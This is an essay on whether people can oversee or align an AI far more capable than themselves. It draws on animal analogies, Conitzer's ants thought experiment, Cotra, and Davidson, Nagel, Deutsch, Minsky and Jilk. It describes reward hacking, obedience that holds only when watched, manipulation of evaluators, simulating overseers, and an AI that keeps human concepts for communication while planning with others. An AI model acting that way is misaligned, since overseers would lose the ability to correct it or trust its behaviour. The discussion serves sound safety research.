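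The listeners only rated the recordings, so the study doesn't show how much extra food a cat gets by purring this way, or how cats come to do it. The University of Sussex's *Research reveals how cats purrfect the art of exploitation* reports that not all cats purr this way, and that the habit seems to develop most often in cats that live with one person. This would make sense if cats learn it from their owner's reactions, since a purr is easy to overlook in a busy household. If so, the owner is also giving feedback, by feeding the cat when it makes the right sound.

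The cat seems to influence its far more capable owner without understanding how the owner's mind works. The purr has this effect because people already tend to respond to cries. It conveys little beyond urgency, and the owner can't learn from it what a good life for a cat would be.

The owner can also decide how to respond to the signal. If a vet says the cat is overweight, the owner may understand the purr perfectly and still put out less food. She may buy an automatic feeder so that she can sleep. She may also make decisions unrelated to the purr, such as having the cat neutered. She may do all this out of concern for the cat, but she acts on her own idea of what is good for it.

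Developers have a large advantage over cats because they can change the AI system itself, while a cat can't directly change its owner's brain. Developers could therefore try to give the system a concern for people that it lacked, and they can test whether this has worked before they rely on it. People can also express far more in language than a cat can by purring.

But the cat has an advantage that developers may lack. Its owner is another mammal, in which evolution had already built and tested a tendency to care for helpless creatures. Ants that wanted to align humans would have far fewer existing tendencies to appeal to. A language model learns about human care from text, but that doesn't mean a cry for help would move it to act. Once developers stop training a system, their position is more like the cat's, because they can only appeal to whatever goals the system already has.

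### Dogs as the product of training

Selective breeding gives people much more control over animals than rewards do, because breeders can change inherited tendencies. Some people therefore consider it a better model of AI training than natural selection, which favours reproduction but produced humans who use condoms. Breeders choose which behaviour to select for and raise the animals in the setting where they want that behaviour. They can also correct problems in the next generation, unlike the designer in Byrnes's story, who left for 100,000 years.

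Breeding has produced dogs that herd sheep without killing them and dogs that retrieve shot birds without damaging them, and most pets live safely with small children. In an experiment that Dmitri Belyaev started in the Soviet Union in 1959, researchers bred farm foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, some of the foxes wagged their tails and sought out human company. This is good evidence that consistent selection can change how animals feel about people, even if the breeders don't understand the animals' brains.

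Breeders also get what they select for even when it isn't good for the dog or its owner. Breeders who selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. The dogs met the breeders' standard, but the standard left out something most owners care about. A reward model can likewise leave out things people care about.

In other respects AI training is more precise than breeding. Breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear in a litter, while training adjusts all of a model's parameters directly. A dog's genes also contain nothing like an explicit concept of what people want from a companion, so breeders can only strengthen or weaken simpler tendencies, such as fear of strangers or the urge to chase. A language model has learned such concepts from text, so training could in principle connect its behaviour to them. These advantages don't establish that the connection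 forms, or that it holds when nobody is checking.

An experiment with dogs gives some reason for caution. In a 2003 study, Josep Call and colleagues placed food on the floor and forbade dogs to take it. The dogs took more of it when the experimenter left the room, turned away or closed her eyes than when she watched them. Thousands of years of breeding and a lifetime of training had made the dogs obedient, but their obedience depended partly on whether a person was watching.

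How a dog behaves when unwatched hardly matters, because it can do little beyond stealing some food. Its owner controls the doors, the food and the vet's appointments. If a dog bites someone, people can restrain it and stop breeding from it. The docility people observe is therefore that of an animal that depends on them and usually loses any serious conflict. Breeders never selected among dogs that could outwit them, and never had to find out how such a dog would behave.

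A dog that loves its owner's company might want her to be happy, or it might only want her to be near. Either goal would lead an ordinary dog to behave in much the same way, greeting her at the door, following her around the house and whining when she leaves for work. Breeders who reward affection can't tell the goals apart and have had little reason to try. But a dog that understood locks and employment contracts would let her go to work if it wanted her to be happy, and keep her at home if it only wanted her near.

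## Thought experiments and philosophical arguments about communication with a superior mind

Nobody can observe how a pet cleverer than its owner would treat her, or observe a system as far ahead of people as people are ahead of ants. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer therefore puts humans in the role of the more intelligent system. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them, and asks what the ants should have wanted from the arrangement.

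Conitzer's essay appeared in January 2026 as a chapter of *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli. In their introduction, they describe Conitzer's problem as one of "deep epistemic mismatch". A superintelligent system may have options that people have no way of thinking about.

### The ants' side of the bargain

In Conitzer's thought experiment, humans count as aligned with ants if they do what the ants would want, as judged by the ants' own concepts. Looking after the ants in the way a biologist thinks best doesn't count. People who talk about aligning AI usually want to keep some control over what happens rather than leave everything to the machine.

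Conitzer also assumes that the ants can instil any goal they choose. He leaves aside whether training works and asks only whether the result would serve the ants well. He assumes that the ants stay roughly as they are and that we would too. This rules out brain implants and other biological enhancement, though people could still talk to the system and learn from it. Readers have to set aside their sympathy for the subservient humans, who only stand in for machines.

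Conitzer uses an analogy because he can't give a direct example. A superintelligent system would have options that no human could think of, so any option he could describe wouldn't be one of them.

The essay consists of seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, which they hate. None of these jobs requires a theory of disease, so the humans don't have one. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans keep working and are not especially troubled. They resemble an AI system that does very well only at the tasks its overseers can name.

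The humans in the second memoir have more freedom, and their reward is the satisfaction of killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals right beside the colonies, and spear them, sometimes only after the anteaters have eaten many ants. AI researchers call this reward hacking: earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. People could have foreseen the disaster in the usual stories of this kind, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, but the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

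The next three memoirs restrict the humans to prevent such surprises. In the first, the humans study the world in their free time and identify the fungus that is killing the colonies, but they still do only their old jobs for the ants. Training by demonstration might lead to this, as might a rule against acting on theories that ants can't understand. In the second, the humans are allowed only to pass on information, like an AI system that only answers questions. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain a fungus. In the third, the humans are allowed to act on their theories as long as the ants would recognise each action. They steer infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

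In the sixth memoir, the ants' designers declare a few things sacred and leave the rest open. Human laboratories cover Mars, and humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. But the anthill is sacred, so no ant may live in a slightly different one on another planet, even if ants would like to. Conitzer doubts that anyone could separate the sacred things so neatly from everything else. He is also uneasy about a universe that serves one species on one planet, when that species doesn't know what a planet is.

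The last memoir is by a spaceship engineer who works for the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council tries to establish what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it has decided that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop at a faster pace. The Council resembles an AI system that is unsure what people want and tries to infer it from their behaviour. However, an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature, and there may be no fact about what the actual ants would want. The Council could give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be the Council's idea of what is good for ants.

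Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory. Humans who keep to what ants can understand leave most of their knowledge unused, while those who go beyond it act on goals or guesses that the ants can't check. He doesn't claim to have covered every possibility, and he allows that some of the outcomes may not be so bad. That second concession weakens the argument considerably, because an arrangement can fall short of the best imaginable future without being unsafe or useless. An AI system that only answered questions, for example, could be very valuable to people, who can do much more with an answer than an ant can.

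### Less than superintelligence

Many capable researchers develop methods that would not work for the ants. Conitzer suspects this is because they often have a more modest kind of AI in mind, and he describes several such kinds.

One possibility is an AI system that understands every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With effort and help, people could follow its reasoning and still have a useful say in decisions. Conitzer sees little reason to expect AI to stop at that level, given how recently humans appeared.

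Conitzer finds it more realistic that a system could be far better than people at some things and worse at others. It might design and release a deadly organism faster than anyone could respond, but be unable to keep itself running for a year. Or it might only imitate people, without much understanding, and be dangerous because of its speed and scale. He supposes that such an imitator might never make a real conceptual breakthrough in science. OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts make it harder to believe that AI will stop at shallow imitation, at least in mathematics.

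A system could also be unable to outthink people but able to build another system that can. People might want its help preparing for that successor, though it would probably know as little as they do about how things look to a superintelligent mind.

The remaining case is a system that knows vastly more than people about physics and neuroscience but doesn't know what it is like to be human. Conitzer compares it to a philosopher's example of a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. Human feedback has a clear role here, since people would have the one kind of information the system lacks.

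*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that intelligence is a single linear quantity, which is a problem for any scale that runs from ants through people to machines. On this view, even very capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look easy. A system could then be as far ahead of us in designing proteins as we are ahead of ants, but roughly level with us in settling a quarrel between neighbours. The memoirs would apply to its work on proteins, while ordinary feedback might be good enough for the quarrel.

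### Where people differ from ants

Ants signal to each other with chemicals and touch, but they can't describe a wish or ask a question. A patient who knows nothing about fungi can tell her doctor that she wants to get well, and then agree to take a drug she couldn't explain. She has a concept of the result but not of the means. Conitzer's humans needed permission for each kind of action because the ants couldn't say "keep us healthy, however you do it". Such an instruction has its own risk, since a goal that mentions only results also led to the anteater farms. The patient relies on her doctor to share her concept of being well.

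The humans in the memoirs also know ants only from the outside. The Council would have a much easier job if ants had written millions of books, including novels about regret and long disputes over what ants really want. AI systems learn from books like these written by people. Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, expects sufficiently advanced systems to know people better than people know themselves. He contrasts them with the grizzly bears that the activist Timothy Treadwell filmed in Alaska. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among the bears and often spoke of his love for them, until one of them killed him and his girlfriend. The film-maker Werner Herzog saw neither understanding nor mercy in the bears' faces. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems will at least understand people, but he doesn't claim that they will be merciful.

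*Are We Their Chimps?* expresses the hope that a system trained on so much human material would identify with people, somewhat as people identify with chimpanzees, and would therefore protect them. A commenter replied that most people would gladly sacrifice the well-being of chimpanzees for things they care about more. The two could agree about how well the system would understand us and still disagree about whether it would protect us.

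Developers can alter an AI system directly, whereas ants, like cats, can't rewire a human brain. Carlsmith makes this point about stories in which a more advanced species arrives from space, noting that "we get to build the aliens in question". This ability helps only as long as developers can tell a good result from a bad one. If ants could adjust human neurons, they would presumably test the adjusted humans on problems involving bridges and anteaters, but the humans who later built the farms might still pass every test.

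One difficulty remains after all these corrections. People put out sweet bait that contains a slow poison, and ants carry it home and feed it to the colony. By any test an ant can apply, the bait is food. If ants could talk, they could ask whether it was good to eat. But if they couldn't form the concept of a poison that takes days to work, they wouldn't know to ask about one, and they couldn't understand a warning.

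People have already encountered options that their concepts didn't cover. In 1800 a doctor would have called a man dead once his breathing and heartbeat had stopped for good. By the 1960s, machines could keep the heart beating in a body whose brain would never work again, and surgeons wanted to know whether they could transplant that heart. The old concept of death didn't settle whether such a patient was dead, because nobody had needed to choose between the heart and the brain as the test. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed counting these patients as dead, and many countries later adopted a similar rule.

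In that case doctors could explain the new situation, and people could decide how to extend their concept. Conitzer's argument is strongest when no explanation would make the new situation clear to people. They could then neither apply the old concept nor extend it themselves, so the system would have to extend it for them, as the Council does for the ants.

### Honey and mice

Ants also feature in arguments about whether a superior AI would trade with people instead of pushing them aside. Sceptics point out that we don't trade with ants, implying that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't simply take. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is broadly wrong and that the main obstacle is communication. If we could offer the ants in our kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in return for all leaving at once, both sides would be better off. Ants may also lack the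 necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so Grace concludes that the main reason we don't trade with ants wouldn't prevent an AI from trading with us.

Her argument works best for bargains both sides can describe. An ant could judge the honey deal because it knows about honey and leaving, but it could not judge a deal whose most important term it couldn't understand. The poisoned bait would look as attractive as the honey. Trade also leaves the stronger party's goals unchanged, as in the partnership between people and honeyguides, so at best it could replace some of what feedback is meant to achieve.

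In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes), Ajeya Cotra imagines aliens, less advanced than we are, who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years. They could experiment on mice to find out whether to fear the humans. Cotra thinks they would learn little about this from mice and would do better to reason from what they already believe. Likewise, we might learn little from experiments on today's AI models about whether a far more capable system would try to take over.

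She calls the example deliberately over-extreme, and has significantly more hope for experiments on small models. That hope is reasonable, because a small language model and its successor may share a training method and much of their training data, which makes them more alike than a mouse and an astronaut. From mice, the aliens could learn that mammals feel pain, feed their young and repeat actions that get them food, but they would learn nothing about treaties or the breaking of treaties.

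Cotra also describes results that would change her mind about training with human feedback. Researchers would first show that a model can recognise the colour red. They would then predict that rewarding it for approaching red objects will teach it to approach purple ones instead, because training produces that goal more naturally, and the prediction would have to come true. If researchers could do this many times in different fields, it would show that they understood how training fails to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. She could then be more confident in a prediction that a powerful model wouldn't learn to manipulate its evaluators.

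### Could a language be untranslatable?

Some philosophers would say that the worry about an utterly alien mind is incoherent. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) attacks the idea that different minds could organise experience in ways that have nothing in common. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or a set of mutually translatable languages. A completely different scheme would then require a language that nobody could translate into ours.

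Davidson thinks that we have no grasp of what truth in a language is without translation, so we can't explain what makes an untranslatable language a language rather than noise by saying that its sentences are largely true. To explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true, an English speaker says that it is true if snow is white, which translates it. If no translation is possible, she can't say what would make any of the sentences true, so she can't give any content to the claim that most of them are.

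A partial failure of translation seems easier to imagine. Davidson's example is a companion who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position. The speaker may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" for what others call a ketch. A listener can decide between these only by assuming that most of his other beliefs are true and that his other words mean what she thinks they mean. So she can find local disagreements only against a background of agreement. According to Davidson, she can never clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

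The weakest step in Davidson's argument is the move from what we could recognise to what could exist. We may be unable to recognise an untranslatable language as a language, but that seems to reflect our own limits. Davidson would reply that the idea of a language nobody could interpret, even in principle, is empty. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about who counts as a speaker or thinker. A system that models the world as quantum fields might not have beliefs in his sense, but it could still choose its actions very effectively. Showing that it had no conceptual scheme would do little to help the people affected by those actions.

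Language models also complicate the argument because they speak our languages fluently. They easily pass Davidson's test because people understand most of what they say. But the concepts they use in conversation may not be the ones that guide their choices.

Davidson considers a case that resembles one plan for overseeing AI. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Small differences might add up along the chain until translation fails. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have reason to wonder whether we had understood them. He takes this doubt as a sign that the idea of an untranslatable language has no content. Developers who rely on a trusted model to interpret a stronger one, and on that one to interpret a still stronger one, would face the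 same doubt as a practical problem.

### People who stay nine

Thomas Nagel replies to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He starts with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and can never understand Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism or Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. He then imagines a species whose members all have this limitation. We could translate everything they said into part of our language, but they could not translate all of our language into theirs.

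Next, Nagel supposes that we don't exist. Nobody could then say what the permanent nine-year-olds were missing, but electricity and magnetism would work as before. If one of them took up philosophy and argued that it makes no sense to speak of facts they could never express, he would be wrong. Finally, Nagel puts us in their position. Beings who stood to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds could truthfully say that some things are beyond us. Those things would be beyond us even if no such beings existed.

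This is a good argument that reality could exceed what people can think. It is weaker evidence that reality does so, because we know what the nine-year-olds are missing only by having it ourselves. It also doesn't show how much lies beyond us, or whether any of it would matter to the choices an AI system makes on our behalf. For example, a fact about the early universe might be forever beyond us without affecting any hospital patient.

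Nagel's people are a better model for human overseers than ants are, because a guardian could understand them even though they couldn't always understand him. He would know what they meant by "ill", "unfair" or "don't hurt the dog". They could tell him what they wanted and see whether he had kept the dog safe. But they couldn't judge whether a clinical trial was well designed or whether he had invested their savings sensibly. If he asked them to choose between two pension plans, they might well choose based on how attractive the brochures were.

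Cotra discusses a training scheme in which the judges know a little more at each stage. A system talks to third-graders while sixth-graders rate its honesty, then talks to sixth-graders while ninth-graders rate it, and so on. The hope is that the system will learn always to be honest because someone better informed is checking. But the series must end with the best-informed people the developers can employ, and a capable system could simulate those people at every stage, as it could simulate the more diligent observer in the diamond example. If the Catholic Church had trained a system in the 1400s with its most brilliant scholars as judges, complete honesty would not have earned the highest ratings.

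### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people could ever be in the position of Nagel's nine-year-olds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that anyone can understand.

Deutsch's argument draws on the theory of computation. Any ordinary computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that, under the laws of physics, such a computer can also simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on in a brain or an AI system. He concludes that a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools, as they have since they began to write. In his view, to claim that a truth must remain beyond us, however much time and equipment we have, is to claim that the world isn't fully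 explicable, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

However, a person can run a program without understanding what it does. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding either the questions or his answers. Deutsch also thinks that understanding takes more than following steps. He thinks it means creating explanations, and he believes that this ability doesn't come in higher and lower kinds. But the theory of computation doesn't establish this last claim, because it shows only that a person could carry out every step of a superior mind's reasoning, not that she would ever understand it.

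Time also limits what a person can understand. Suppose a system reaches a decision in one second, using 10¹⁵ elementary steps. A person who worked through one step per second would need about 32 million years. Nobody needs to follow every step, as Deutsch would point out, because a good explanation of the decision is much shorter than the process that produced it. But someone has to find that explanation, and it has to be short enough to understand in a human lifetime. If an overseer must approve a treatment this afternoon, being able to understand it eventually helps her little.

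Conitzer considers a similar view and finds it fairly plausible that people can keep learning with the help of language, culture and some AI. But he doubts that anyone can be confident that people could eventually understand everything important. As possible evidence that they couldn't, he mentions quantum physics, which people still don't understand intuitively a century after its development. Deutsch would reject this example. He thinks quantum theory is perfectly intelligible as a description of many parallel universes, and that physicists have been slow to accept this. Many physicists disagree with him, so the example isn't strong evidence for either side.

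### Ideas that every mind should find

People would need to share some concepts with a superior mind to communicate with it, even if they could not understand everything it knows. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argues that such shared concepts would exist. All minds have limited time, space and materials, so he expects any intelligence to represent things, causes and goals, and to break hard problems into easier ones. He also proposes that if relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical (the "sparseness principle").

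Minsky arrived at this principle partly through an experiment. He and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to examine all possible Turing machines, starting with the simplest. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Of the first few thousand they examined, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

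This is because there are so few short tables of rules. In one common format, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three. There are countless ways to alter the results of counting slightly, but too few short tables to produce them all. Almost all of these variants therefore need a much longer table, and a mind that tries simple ideas first will discover ordinary counting long before it reaches them.

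Minsky shows that changing one fact of arithmetic changes many others. Suppose someone decides that 139 and 145 are the same number. Their difference must then be zero, so 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Arithmetic no longer works for keeping track of sheep. This is why he thinks people can communicate perfectly about numbers even if their minds differ in other ways. His argument differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which relies on patterns in the world. The creatures he imagines would find arithmetic by searching through possible processes, whatever world they lived in.

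Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and writes that sparseness has to fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. He also warns against guessing from introspection which everyday concepts are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy only because very complex machinery in the brain does it for us. Consent or fairness may feel equally obvious and be just as complicated underneath. If so, Minsky's argument gives reason to expect agreement only about numbers and perhaps basic trade, much as Yudkowsky expected AI systems to share our concept of an electron sooner than our values.

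Sparseness could also work against the people giving feedback. Minsky asks whether two people could mean different things by "green" and never notice. He thinks this is unlikely, because one meaning would probably be vastly more complicated than the other, and both people would learn the simpler one first. But a learner that prefers the simplest concept will learn the intended one only if it is the simplest that fits. In CoinRun, "go right" fitted every training level and was presumably simpler than "find the coin".

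Minsky also imagines a critic who asks about aliens too advanced for us to understand their concerns. He concedes that communication with them may be infeasible. His argument may hold only for the early stages of a mind's evolution, when it still has to worry about survival and controlling its surroundings. He hopes that even such aliens would have to keep track of time and space, and that we could talk to them about that. Sharing those concepts would let us agree on a meeting place, but it probably wouldn't be enough for us to agree on what makes a life go well.

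### A system that wants to use our science

A superior AI would probably start with people's books rather than discover everything for itself. Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, uses this to argue that a system with no grasp of human concepts couldn't easily start an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a more intelligent successor without human help.

Jilk's argument depends on his account of a concept as a word with a two-way connection to a rich store of experience. Someone who walks past an old building may think "bank", which brings to mind mortgages, a stack of notes or the echo in a marble lobby, and each of these can prompt further words. A system that only manipulates symbols has the words without the experience. To give it human physics, someone would have to tell it, for example, what light is. They could mention the sun, lightning and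 fire, but the system would also need to recognise new cases, identify the instruments that measure light, and distinguish a physics textbook from a poem. If a programmer entered the speed of light as a number, they would face the same difficulty with the next term.

A system without human concepts would have to rediscover much of human knowledge before it could build better computers. It would need to learn about moving objects, tools, mining and refining, and eventually semiconductors, without knowing that it needed any of them. People took about 100,000 years to do this. Jilk expects a machine to be faster, but still far too slow for an intelligence explosion. It would also be easy to stop, because it couldn't predict how people would try to interfere with it or recognise when they were deceiving it.

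He admits one exception, which is that there might be an enormous shortcut to the necessary knowledge and a system with the right design might happen to find it. He knows of no evidence for such a shortcut, and he thinks a system that skipped most of what people know would be unusually vulnerable to people.

This is a strong argument against a system that understands nothing about us and soon overtakes us anyway. The objection has become less urgent because today's models learn from human writing and routinely use human science, so few people now worry about a powerful AI that doesn't know what "light" means.

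The argument also doesn't rule out a partial mismatch, because a system can use our science without sharing all our concepts. To build a better chip, it has to understand what people mean by "electron" and "silicon". It may need our concept of "suspicious" to avoid being stopped. But it has no comparable need to settle whether a treatment that changes someone's personality leaves her "the same person", or which of two unfamiliar futures is more dignified.

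The argument also doesn't require the system to think in human concepts when it makes decisions. Jilk says the human-like faculty might be only a module that the system consults, while most of its thinking uses other kinds of cognition. The module would have to be active all the time, but the rest of the system could ignore its results.

Later in his paper, Jilk describes how new software that can't use its predecessor's data directly sometimes includes a compatibility mode that imitates the old version. People can keep using their old files, but that mode gives them only limited access to the new version's capabilities. An AI system might come to treat human concepts similarly, using them to read physics papers and talk to its overseers but using something else to plan. The overseers would find that it understood everything they said, but their corrections might mainly improve how it communicates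 and have less effect on how it plans.
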